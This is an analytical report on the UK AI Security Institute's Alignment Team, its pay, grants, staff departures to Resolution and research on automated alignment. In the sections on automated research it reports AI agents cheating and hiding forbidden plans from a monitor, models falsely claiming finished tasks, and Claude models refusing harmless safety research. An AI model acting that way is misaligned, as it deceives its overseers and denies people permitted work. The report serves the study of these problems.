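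Pay may be part of the reason for the shortage, though Irving does not say so. The advertised totals did not change between June 2025 and June 2026. At the level where the research manager's pay began, the base salary rose by £2,235 but the technical allowance fell by the same amount, so the only gain was a larger pension contribution, which the government calculates on base salary. The highest total, £145,000, is little more than double the lowest. Someone a year or two into their career can live well on £85,000, but a research director at an AI company would probably have to take a large pay cut to join the institute.

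### Advice for the people who hold grants

The Alignment Project offers another kind of teaching. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave each shortlisted applicant and research sponsor four weeks to turn a problem statement of at most 500 words into a full proposal. The two also agreed how closely the sponsor would follow the project if it won a grant. Grantees would then have a kick-off meeting, possible check-ins with the sponsor, and a final report for the fund's staff to review. The institute says on the fund's home page that the Alignment Team can provide a researcher for grantees to "bounce ideas off" throughout a project.

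This suits the people the fund attracted. A professor of economics at Yale already knows how to do research, and mainly needs someone to say which assumptions about AI systems are realistic and whether a result would fill a gap in a safety case. A fairly junior member of the Alignment Team who knows the debate sketch well could do that, so the lack of senior staff matters less for these grantees than inside the institute. It is a bigger problem when the professor has chosen the wrong question, because a junior adviser may not notice or may be reluctant to say so.

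The four weeks of help were part of the selection timetable, so every shortlisted applicant who followed it had some. It is harder to tell from outside how much advice grantees have had since then. An hour a month for each of 60 projects would take 720 hours a year, nearly half of one person's working time, not counting time spent reading drafts. The same small team would have to do this alongside its own research and the training of its own juniors.

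The sponsor's roles as helper and judge may also conflict. Sponsors may take part in monitoring the milestones on which payment depends, so a grantee who suspects that an idea has failed has a reason to hide this from the person best placed to help. Doctoral supervisors have the same two roles, and most students manage. But the institute kept sponsors off the panel that chose the projects, and it could separate the roles again by having someone else approve the milestones.

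### What the papers show about careers

Published papers give better evidence that skill is being passed on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from May 2026, has four authors, all at the institute. Aleksandr Bowkis is listed first and Irving last, where machine learning papers usually put the senior adviser. A footnote traces the problem of pieces of evidence sharing the same mistake to a 2020 proposal by Christiano and to 2022 work by Irving and others. Irving was at DeepMind in 2022, so he brought the problem with him to the government, where it became central to a paper that Bowkis led.

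Marie Buhl, who came from policy research, changed subject more visibly than most. She became first author of the debate safety case sketch and then second author of the paper with Bowkis. Pfau is also an author of both papers, but arrived with a related interest that the institute gave Pfau the opportunity to develop.

David Africa took the next step, from doing research to supervising it. After researching consistency training with Mani, he supervised the follow-up by Imran and colleagues, and he has since moved to Resolution. When Irving explained Resolution's plans to 80,000 Hours, he took this line of work as a sign that heavy training can damage useful structure in a model's behaviour while lighter training may preserve it. Researchers at Anthropic also relied on Africa and Mani's finding when they designed an experiment.

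These examples are encouraging, but people who publish are the easiest to trace. Someone who joined the institute, got an hour of advice a month and left after a year without a paper would not appear among them. The papers also don't show how much any of the four learned at the institute and how much they already knew.

To find out whether it trains oversight researchers, the institute would need to follow everyone it hired at junior level. It would record their experience on arrival, how much time a senior researcher gave them each week, when they first led a project, and whether they later supervised anyone. Two or three years later, it would check whether they still worked on oversight, at the institute or elsewhere. It could then compare them with applicants who turned down an offer or narrowly missed one. For grantees, it would check whether they and their students publish on alignment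 after the money ends.

### Field building or machines

All this assumes that the field will still need such people when they finish training. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the Alignment Team had bet on field building, and that Resolution, which relies heavily on automated research, was "pivoting more to the machines".

Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments. A computer can check a proof, and AI models are better at tasks where a computer can check the answer. He imagines people looking for good definitions and simple models of alignment, while machines propose conjectures, prove them, search for counterexamples and run numerical tests. He accepts that machines may eventually find the definitions too.

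The error in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem shows how this division might work. A proof checker would have rejected the theorem, because it was false under the definition of stability then in use. But someone still had to find a definition that made the theorem true and described arguments people might want to have. Choosing definitions takes judgement, which theorists usually acquire by first proving many smaller results. If machines take over the smaller proofs, the field will save a lot of time but may lose its usual way of training people to choose definitions.

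Researchers at Anthropic have already automated some experimental work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the scalable oversight problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. They reported that the agents did better than human researchers. They also argued that the field has far more good research directions than people to pursue them, and the institute's grants and hiring were meant to relieve that shortage of people. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, asked whether models that help build their successors could also help align them.

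### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find training methods that make models behave better. They chose ten failures for which public tests already existed:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers
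- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how it performed. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

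The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 per cent, it closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

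The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, compared with $150 for a researcher.

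However, the people could not test their ideas. If the roughly 150 methods in a run were spread evenly over 48 hours, the agents had tried about 20 by the time they overtook the best person. The comparison is therefore between an untested proposal and the best of about 20 tested ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results.

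The gap between agents and humans on deception depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the performance gap and six human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over all their proposals, while the agents' figure counts only their best method in each run. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. On that measure, the best person closed between 60 and just over 70 per cent of the gap without running any experiments.

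Another result bears more directly on whether the field needs experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an expert's suggestion did not help the agents on problems like these.

The agents still relied on experts in another way, because both groups began by reading published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a run, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it fits with how the agents worked, which was to search quickly through areas that human researchers had already begun to explore.

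Monitoring also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, though some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

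In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model's audit score to 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the released version. Africa and Mani had found that treating one flaw can strengthen another, so Chen and colleagues made Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on this same audit, which covers only those ten failures.

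Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes their findings more fairly because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

### Errors that reviewers would miss

The institute's researchers had argued three months earlier that the remaining work is of a different kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe, with people doing less of the work at each step. At the end of every step, someone has to estimate the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

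A crisp task, such as writing a proof that a computer can check, has a clear standard of success. A fuzzy task has no such standard, though some are easy to judge anyway, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these, because nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in staged situations, and then decide how much they can infer from the result about the real danger.

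People make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered from that error, but a company that wrongly trusts a very capable model may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

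They expect errors by AI agents to be harder to catch than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes will be ones that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also write far more papers than anyone can read carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

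There is already some evidence of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The paper does not compare how often reviewers miss mistakes made by agents and by people, so its claim that the problem will be worse for agents rests on argument.

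It considers two ways to train agents for these tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they couldn't confirm that it had if nobody can judge the agent's work on the real task. The alternative is scalable oversight, which gives people smaller parts of the work to judge. Even those parts may be difficult, and the problem of combining related evidence remains. Automation therefore makes the original problem more urgent, since developers would need to solve it before they could trust the agents to solve the rest.

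### Where the two papers disagree

Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument, and they thank Bowkis for feedback. They cite the argument as a reason to work on failures with agreed tests, where methods are judged by a score rather than someone's opinion. They add that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than ability in some areas, because some failures may appear only when a model has worked alone for days.

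They disagree mainly about how far success on known failures can take the field. Anthropic says it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, and the experiment with Sonnet 5 is a small trial of that. For Bowkis and colleagues, the hard part is deciding what a score of 65 per cent on ten failures shows about a model that might behave well only during tests.

The evidence in Anthropic's study could also share a mistake, because Opus 4.8 designed the training methods, monitored the code and reviewed the suspected cheating. A blind spot in the model may affect all three stages. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its bad intentions, but says future models may not. The unseen test and the larger models protect against some errors, but not against a failure that nobody thought to test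 for.

Irving is an author of the institute's paper, but he is now betting on automation at Resolution. The two views are compatible if machines mostly prove theorems and people mostly decide which theorems matter. He told 80,000 Hours that companies could automate experiments on today's AI misbehaviour without automating the harder work of predicting when current methods will fail. That supports keeping people with good judgement, but it doesn't settle where the field will find new ones.

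### What people would still need to learn

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. The institute's recent hiring fits the first of these jobs, as its red team has advertised for researchers to test for dangers that current benchmarks do not cover. The team had recently found that Claude models sometimes refused to help with harmless AI safety research, and Anthropic then tested for the problem and fixed it in its next model. An agent that only improves scores on existing tests would not have found this problem.

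Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at a later stage to that of an organisation that funds research and evaluates the results. The Alignment Team's research sponsors already do something similar when they judge whether they will learn anything about safety from a statistician's or a physicist's project. So the grant programme may be training its own staff in a skill that automation would make more valuable, even if few grantees stay in the field.

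Junior jobs are also changing. For the Model Transparency post, the AI Security Institute wants people who can direct AI agents and check the quality of their work, and research scientists with a good sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Earlier generations developed that sense by writing code and running experiments themselves. A recruit who has an agent do this work from the first week will finish more projects, but may learn less about how an experiment can mislead.

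Researchers could test how much this matters. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts a research problem that people have already solved, with help from an AI model whose training data ended before the answer came out. The researchers would vary how the teams work and review results, then see which teams reach the right conclusion. They could also add a group of experienced alignment researchers to measure what years of training contribute. If the novices and their agents do just as well, the institute would have less reason to spend scarce senior time on mentoring. If they accept convincing errors that the experienced group catches, the shortage of senior researchers will limit how much automated research anyone can safely use.

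## Could the institute keep its people and its programme? The events of 2026

The institute's shortage of senior researchers got worse in 2026. On 15 May Irving announced that he was leaving for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that he could do his work only in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and that his partner was better off in the United States. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he had mixed feelings about leaving and would miss the institute. He promised to stay on as an adviser and help persuade good candidates to join.

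Nothing he has said in public suggests that working for a government made him leave. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he arrived. It became a little more bureaucratic as it grew, but staff kept working to simplify its processes. He also thought that officials who got results by doing things differently tended to get more freedom.

Irving moved for family reasons, but that doesn't explain why colleagues went with him. Resolution has researchers working remotely from London, so joining it did not necessarily mean emigrating. Its launch post explains why the founders started a new organisation, but not why each of them left their old job. They may have wanted to keep working with Irving, preferred the new research plan, or needed the money. Their departure is therefore weak evidence for or against government as an employer.

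### From Sequent to a $160 million grant

The new non-profit launched on 10 June under the name Sequent. Three of its seven founders came from the institute: Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, which works on alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that applies geometry to how neural networks learn. Resolution said more researchers from the Alignment Team were joining too, but did not name them.

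The organisation changed its name after two weeks. A friend and former colleague had launched a company called Sequent about a month earlier, to work on formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should). The new name, Resolution, refers to both a method of proof in logic and a technique in geometry for smoothing out awkward points, which suits an organisation that is half debate theorists and half geometers.

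The founders had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if they could show that many automated investigations worked side by side. By late August they had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is firm. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

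The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. The firm part of Resolution's grant is three times that, and it goes to one organisation instead of 60 projects. It is also nine times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project opened. Resolution has not said how long the money must last, so these comparisons show the size of the commitment, not of an annual budget.

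Coefficient Giving also moved quickly, confirming the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project announced its first awards almost seven months after it opened. The institute was running an open competition with more than 800 applicants and had to account for public money, whereas Coefficient Giving had one proposal to judge, from people with long records in the field. Both timetables were reasonable, but the difference will matter to a researcher who expects superintelligence within three years.

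Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The founders hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they have results. They think much of the new money for AI safety may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Resolution, which left itself free to criticise AI companies, could then depend partly on those companies' success.

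Irving can now give alignment his full attention, and Resolution's research directors will report to him. The new organisation continues the work on debate that began at OpenAI, but debate is a smaller part of its plan than it was of the Alignment Team's. Irving told 80,000 Hours that its six initial areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy.

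### What each employer pays

The institute and Resolution both number their research grades from 3 to 7. The table uses the institute's mid-2026 pay for its Model Transparency team and the salaries in Resolution's September advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*.

| Grade | AISI, London | Resolution, Berkeley | Resolution, in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $236,000 | about £176,000 |
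| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $346,000 | about £258,000 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $451,000 | about £337,000 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $670,000 | about £500,000 |
| 7 | £145,000 | $930,000 | about £694,000 |

The grades may not match exactly, but the descriptions are close enough for a rough comparison. Resolution puts a strong scientist who can reliably complete a well-defined project at grade 3 or 4, and someone who can lead a larger and vaguer area at grade 5. The institute expected most recruits to Model Transparency to join at grade 4 and exceptional ones at grade 5.

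Resolution pays about two and a half times as much as the institute at grade 3 and nearly five times as much at grade 7. The gap is widest for senior researchers, whom the institute already finds hardest to hire. The civil service pension doesn't close the gap, since at grade 4 the institute contributes about £12,800 a year and Resolution's 4 per cent contribution comes to about £10,300. Living costs in Berkeley are high, but hardly high enough to account for the rest.

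A researcher can earn more without leaving London. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026), a February advertisement, offered a salary of £250,000 to £270,000. The institute's highest advertised salary is less than 60% of the bottom of that range. AI companies also often give staff shares, which Resolution says it will not match.

The difference extends to operations staff. According to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, Resolution offers them $198,000, or about £148,000. The Alignment Team had advertised an operations post at £54,415.

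Matching Resolution's pay for ten grade 4 researchers would cost the government only about £1.7 million a year, roughly 6 per cent of what the first grant round awarded. Defending the salaries would be harder. Technical staff at grade 4 already receive about as much in special allowances as in base pay, and ministers would have to explain to other officials, and to voters, why this group's pay should nearly triple. Irving did not mention pay as a reason for leaving, so it is not clear that a rise would have kept anyone. It might do more to attract a successor.

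### Hiring from a small pool

When it launched, Resolution aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later advertisement on the Effective Altruism board describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months. The AI Security Institute, by comparison, says that after nearly three years it has recruited over 100 technical staff across all its subjects. Part of Resolution's grant depends on successful hiring, so it has a financial reason to keep up this pace.

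Resolution acknowledges that the field lacks experienced researchers who could help found new organisations, and that it may add to the shortage by recruiting them itself. The institute is an obvious place to recruit from, since Resolution's founders have worked with its staff and know who is good.

Resolution does not plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring, though it called the likely effect on young researchers unwelcome. The founders think new ideas and research directions will be especially valuable if machines take over much of the routine work, and young researchers have often supplied such ideas in other sciences. They asked for suggestions on how the wider field could create something like postdoctoral posts for young researchers with their own research agendas. They were also talking to organisations that focus on training.

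This policy makes sense for an organisation in a hurry. If superintelligence is two or three years away, a director who spends a year teaching a beginner uses up much of the time left. But the institute had taken on people such as Bowkis and Africa and given them the chance to lead papers. An organisation that hires the people who do this teaching but leaves it to others benefits from training it doesn't provide.

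Parts of Resolution may be less strict than the launch post suggests. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that his group will soon recruit more experienced researchers and plans to take interns and junior researchers later. Agent foundations tries to build a basic theory of how minds reason and act, in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. The group's first five members include Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who are well known in this field. Their interns would learn about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, which is quite different from learning to design a debate protocol.

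The philosophy advertisement is also fairly open. Resolution prefers candidates with a doctorate in a relevant subject or comparable research experience, but does not require either. It also welcomes people new to alignment who can explain clearly why they are changing direction. Senior hires may supervise junior ones. Much as the Alignment Project did, Resolution therefore welcomes established researchers who are new to alignment more readily than people who are new to research.

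Resolution also plans to regrant some of its money, meaning it would pass it on to other organisations. In June it said that it might explore regranting and would meanwhile urge funders to support smaller groups. The firm part of the August grant includes what Resolution calls a small regranting budget, for good alignment research elsewhere and for shared services the community depends on. Resolution has not said how large this budget is, but if it were a tenth of the $108 million, it would be about £8 million, less than a third of the Alignment Project's first round. That would help some groups, but it would not replace a government programme open to any university in the world.

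### The second grant round

The UK government announced the first awards in February and said that a second round was "due to open this summer". In March, UK AISI was still telling readers, in a notice above its list of research questions, to expect applications to reopen in summer 2026.

By 13 August the AI Security Institute had changed its message, saying it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason and referred readers to its general grants page for news. At the end of May that page listed only two older schemes, the Challenge Fund and the closed Systemic Safety Grants, and still advertised a webinar for researchers held in June 2025. The institute does not appear to have opened a newer call for alignment research by early October.

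Several explanations fit the dates. The first round seems to have used up the money. Holness-Tofts, who led the fund's strategy and operations, had left, and so had Irving and Pfau. The remaining staff had about 60 projects to advise and monitor. In July the government abolished the department that housed the institute. All of this happened between February and the August notice, so the timing cannot show which problem mattered most, or whether officials just wanted to see results before spending more.

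Researchers who had planned to apply in summer 2026 learned only that the programme was unlikely to return that year. Waiting for results would be a good reason for the pause, since few of the projects could have finished by August, but the funder could have explained that.

The people most affected are probably the 41 shortlisted applicants who got nothing in the first round. They could have tried again in a second round, which would have taken less work to run because reviewers had already read their full proposals. Other researchers may have spent the spring working out how their own subject bears on alignment. Academics can usually find another use for a proposal, but many will take it back to their old field, where funding deadlines are predictable.

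A gap of a year or two also matters because universities plan slowly. A professor who wants to build a group has to recruit doctoral students who will stay for about four years, and will hesitate to do so on a single grant of two years or less. If funding rounds were regular, the professor could expect that good work might earn more support. The institute has not ruled out such grants, but further academic programmes could be about any of its subjects, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

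### Three directors in about a year

The institute's leadership was changing too. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a senior AI post in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced him in autumn 2025. According to the article, the choice seemed to confirm the institute's focus on national security.

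Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ in 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* names Henry de Zoete as his successor. De Zoete had advised the government on AI, helped to set up the institute, and founded a company that managed household bills. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant with about ten years in various departments, became chief strategy officer.

None of the three directors made a career in alignment research, which is normal for the head of a government body with many technical teams. They relied on others for scientific judgement, chiefly Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. Leung had divided her time since August 2025, when she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 23 September,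 she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of that month for personal reasons. She stays on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

The institute's chief scientist and chief technology officer stopped working there full-time within a few months of each other. Each left for personal reasons and kept an advisory role. The government said it would appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister, but its announcement does not mention a new chief technology officer.

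The changes of director don't seem to have done the Alignment Project much visible harm. Ilott was director when it opened, and Beaumont was director when it made its awards. Losing senior scientists is more serious for alignment, because a new director can keep a programme funded, but it takes a senior scientist to tell a theorist that a proposed definition will fail.

### The end of the founding department

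UKTN also called DSIT a "now scrapped" department, and the government's account supports this. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was redistributing DSIT's functions across other departments. Responsibility for the institute and for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. A new AI Taskforce would sit in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

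The move could help the institute. It had always advertised its direct access to the prime minister's office, and now it belongs to a department at the centre of government. Kanishka Narayan, already the minister responsible for it at DSIT, kept the AI brief, so there is also some continuity. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, he now attends cabinet, which gives AI a higher place in government than it has ever had.

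The same article reports many objections to the reorganisation itself. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision a big mistake that would waste valuable time. Some people in the industry estimated the delay at six months. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimates that creating a new department initially costs at least £15 million, nearly as much as the Alignment Project had when it opened, before counting any lost productivity.

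Hogarth's warning is about the people who stayed. It cannot explain why the founders of Resolution left, since they had launched their organisation six weeks before the reorganisation. The remaining staff had just lost several colleagues to an employer that paid more and was still hiring, and then had to learn a new department's rules. Civil servants who have been through several reorganisations may take this calmly, but a machine-learning researcher who came for the mission, on a fraction of a company salary, has more alternatives and less reason to put up with it.

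### Who remains on the Alignment Team

The team still existed in August, when the AI Security Institute continued to promise grant holders its support. The institute has not made clear publicly who leads the team now, how many people work on it or what they plan to do next.

In its 2025 advertisement for a research manager, AISI said that Hilton headed the Alignment Team and Irving led its research. By early 2026 Hilton was also hiring for a new team. AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* names him as the hiring manager and lists the Alignment Team among the colleagues the new team's members would work with. He may have changed teams or run both for a time.

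Irving, Pfau, Holness-Tofts and Africa have all gone to Resolution. Its announcement did not name everyone who joined from the team, so we can't tell from it whether their co-authors Bowkis and Buhl stayed at the institute. If both stayed, the institute still has two people who know the debate safety case or its difficulties in detail, but if both left, it may have nobody who has led a major paper on the subject.

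The team's recent output is hard to separate from the work of people who have left. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from May, has four authors, two of whom have left. The corrected version of the prover-estimator theorem, from July, gives Irving's affiliation as Resolution. Research takes months to appear, so papers begun at the institute may keep appearing under other organisations' names for some time, and new work by whoever remains may not appear until 2027.

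Other teams at the institute do related work, and some were hiring in 2026:

- Model Transparency, which Joseph Bloom leads, studies why it is getting harder to see what AI models are doing. Its members look for models that recognise tests, hide their reasoning or deliberately perform badly, and they help companies to improve their own alignment tests.
- The Alignment Red Team looks for misaligned behaviour in the newest models.
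- The agentic risk team works out in detail how people could lose control of AI agents, such as through deception by a model that a company uses internally. It then looks for countermeasures that the British government is well placed to introduce.

These groups would be useful to anyone writing a safety case. The agentic risk team, for example, could estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would take, which the debate sketch left to expert judgement. But the groups mostly examine systems that companies have already trained, or prepare for what such systems might do. None of them is responsible for designing a training method that makes honesty the winning strategy. These teams allow the institute to keep a strong programme on misalignment even if its own debate research stops.

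Irving's absence will affect them too, because he advised both Model Transparency and the agentic risk team. He remains an outside adviser, which may make up for some of this loss, but he now runs a growing organisation eight time zones away.

### When a leading scientist goes

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied how the sudden or early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists affected their co-authors. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. It fell most among those who worked on subjects similar to the dead scientist's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or introductions.

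A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at whole fields. After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have held back while the star was alive.

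Both studies are about deaths, which economists can use because they happen more or less at random. Scientists, however, choose when and where to move, often because of something that would have affected their colleagues anyway. The field has also not lost Irving, since he still publishes and advises the institute, and his new organisation has far more money for the work. He has not left a vacancy at the top of the subject for newcomers to fill, though debate theory hardly needed one, because university theorists were already correcting and replacing his protocols while he was at the institute.

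The institute is in a worse position than the field. In the first study, the co-authors lost one person but kept their laboratories and their other colleagues. At the institute, several of the closest collaborators left with the leading scientist, so a fall of 5 to 8 per cent is a poor guide to how much work on debate will continue there. That depends more on whether the institute hires an experienced theorist to work with those who stayed, at a salary about a fifth to a quarter of what Resolution would pay.
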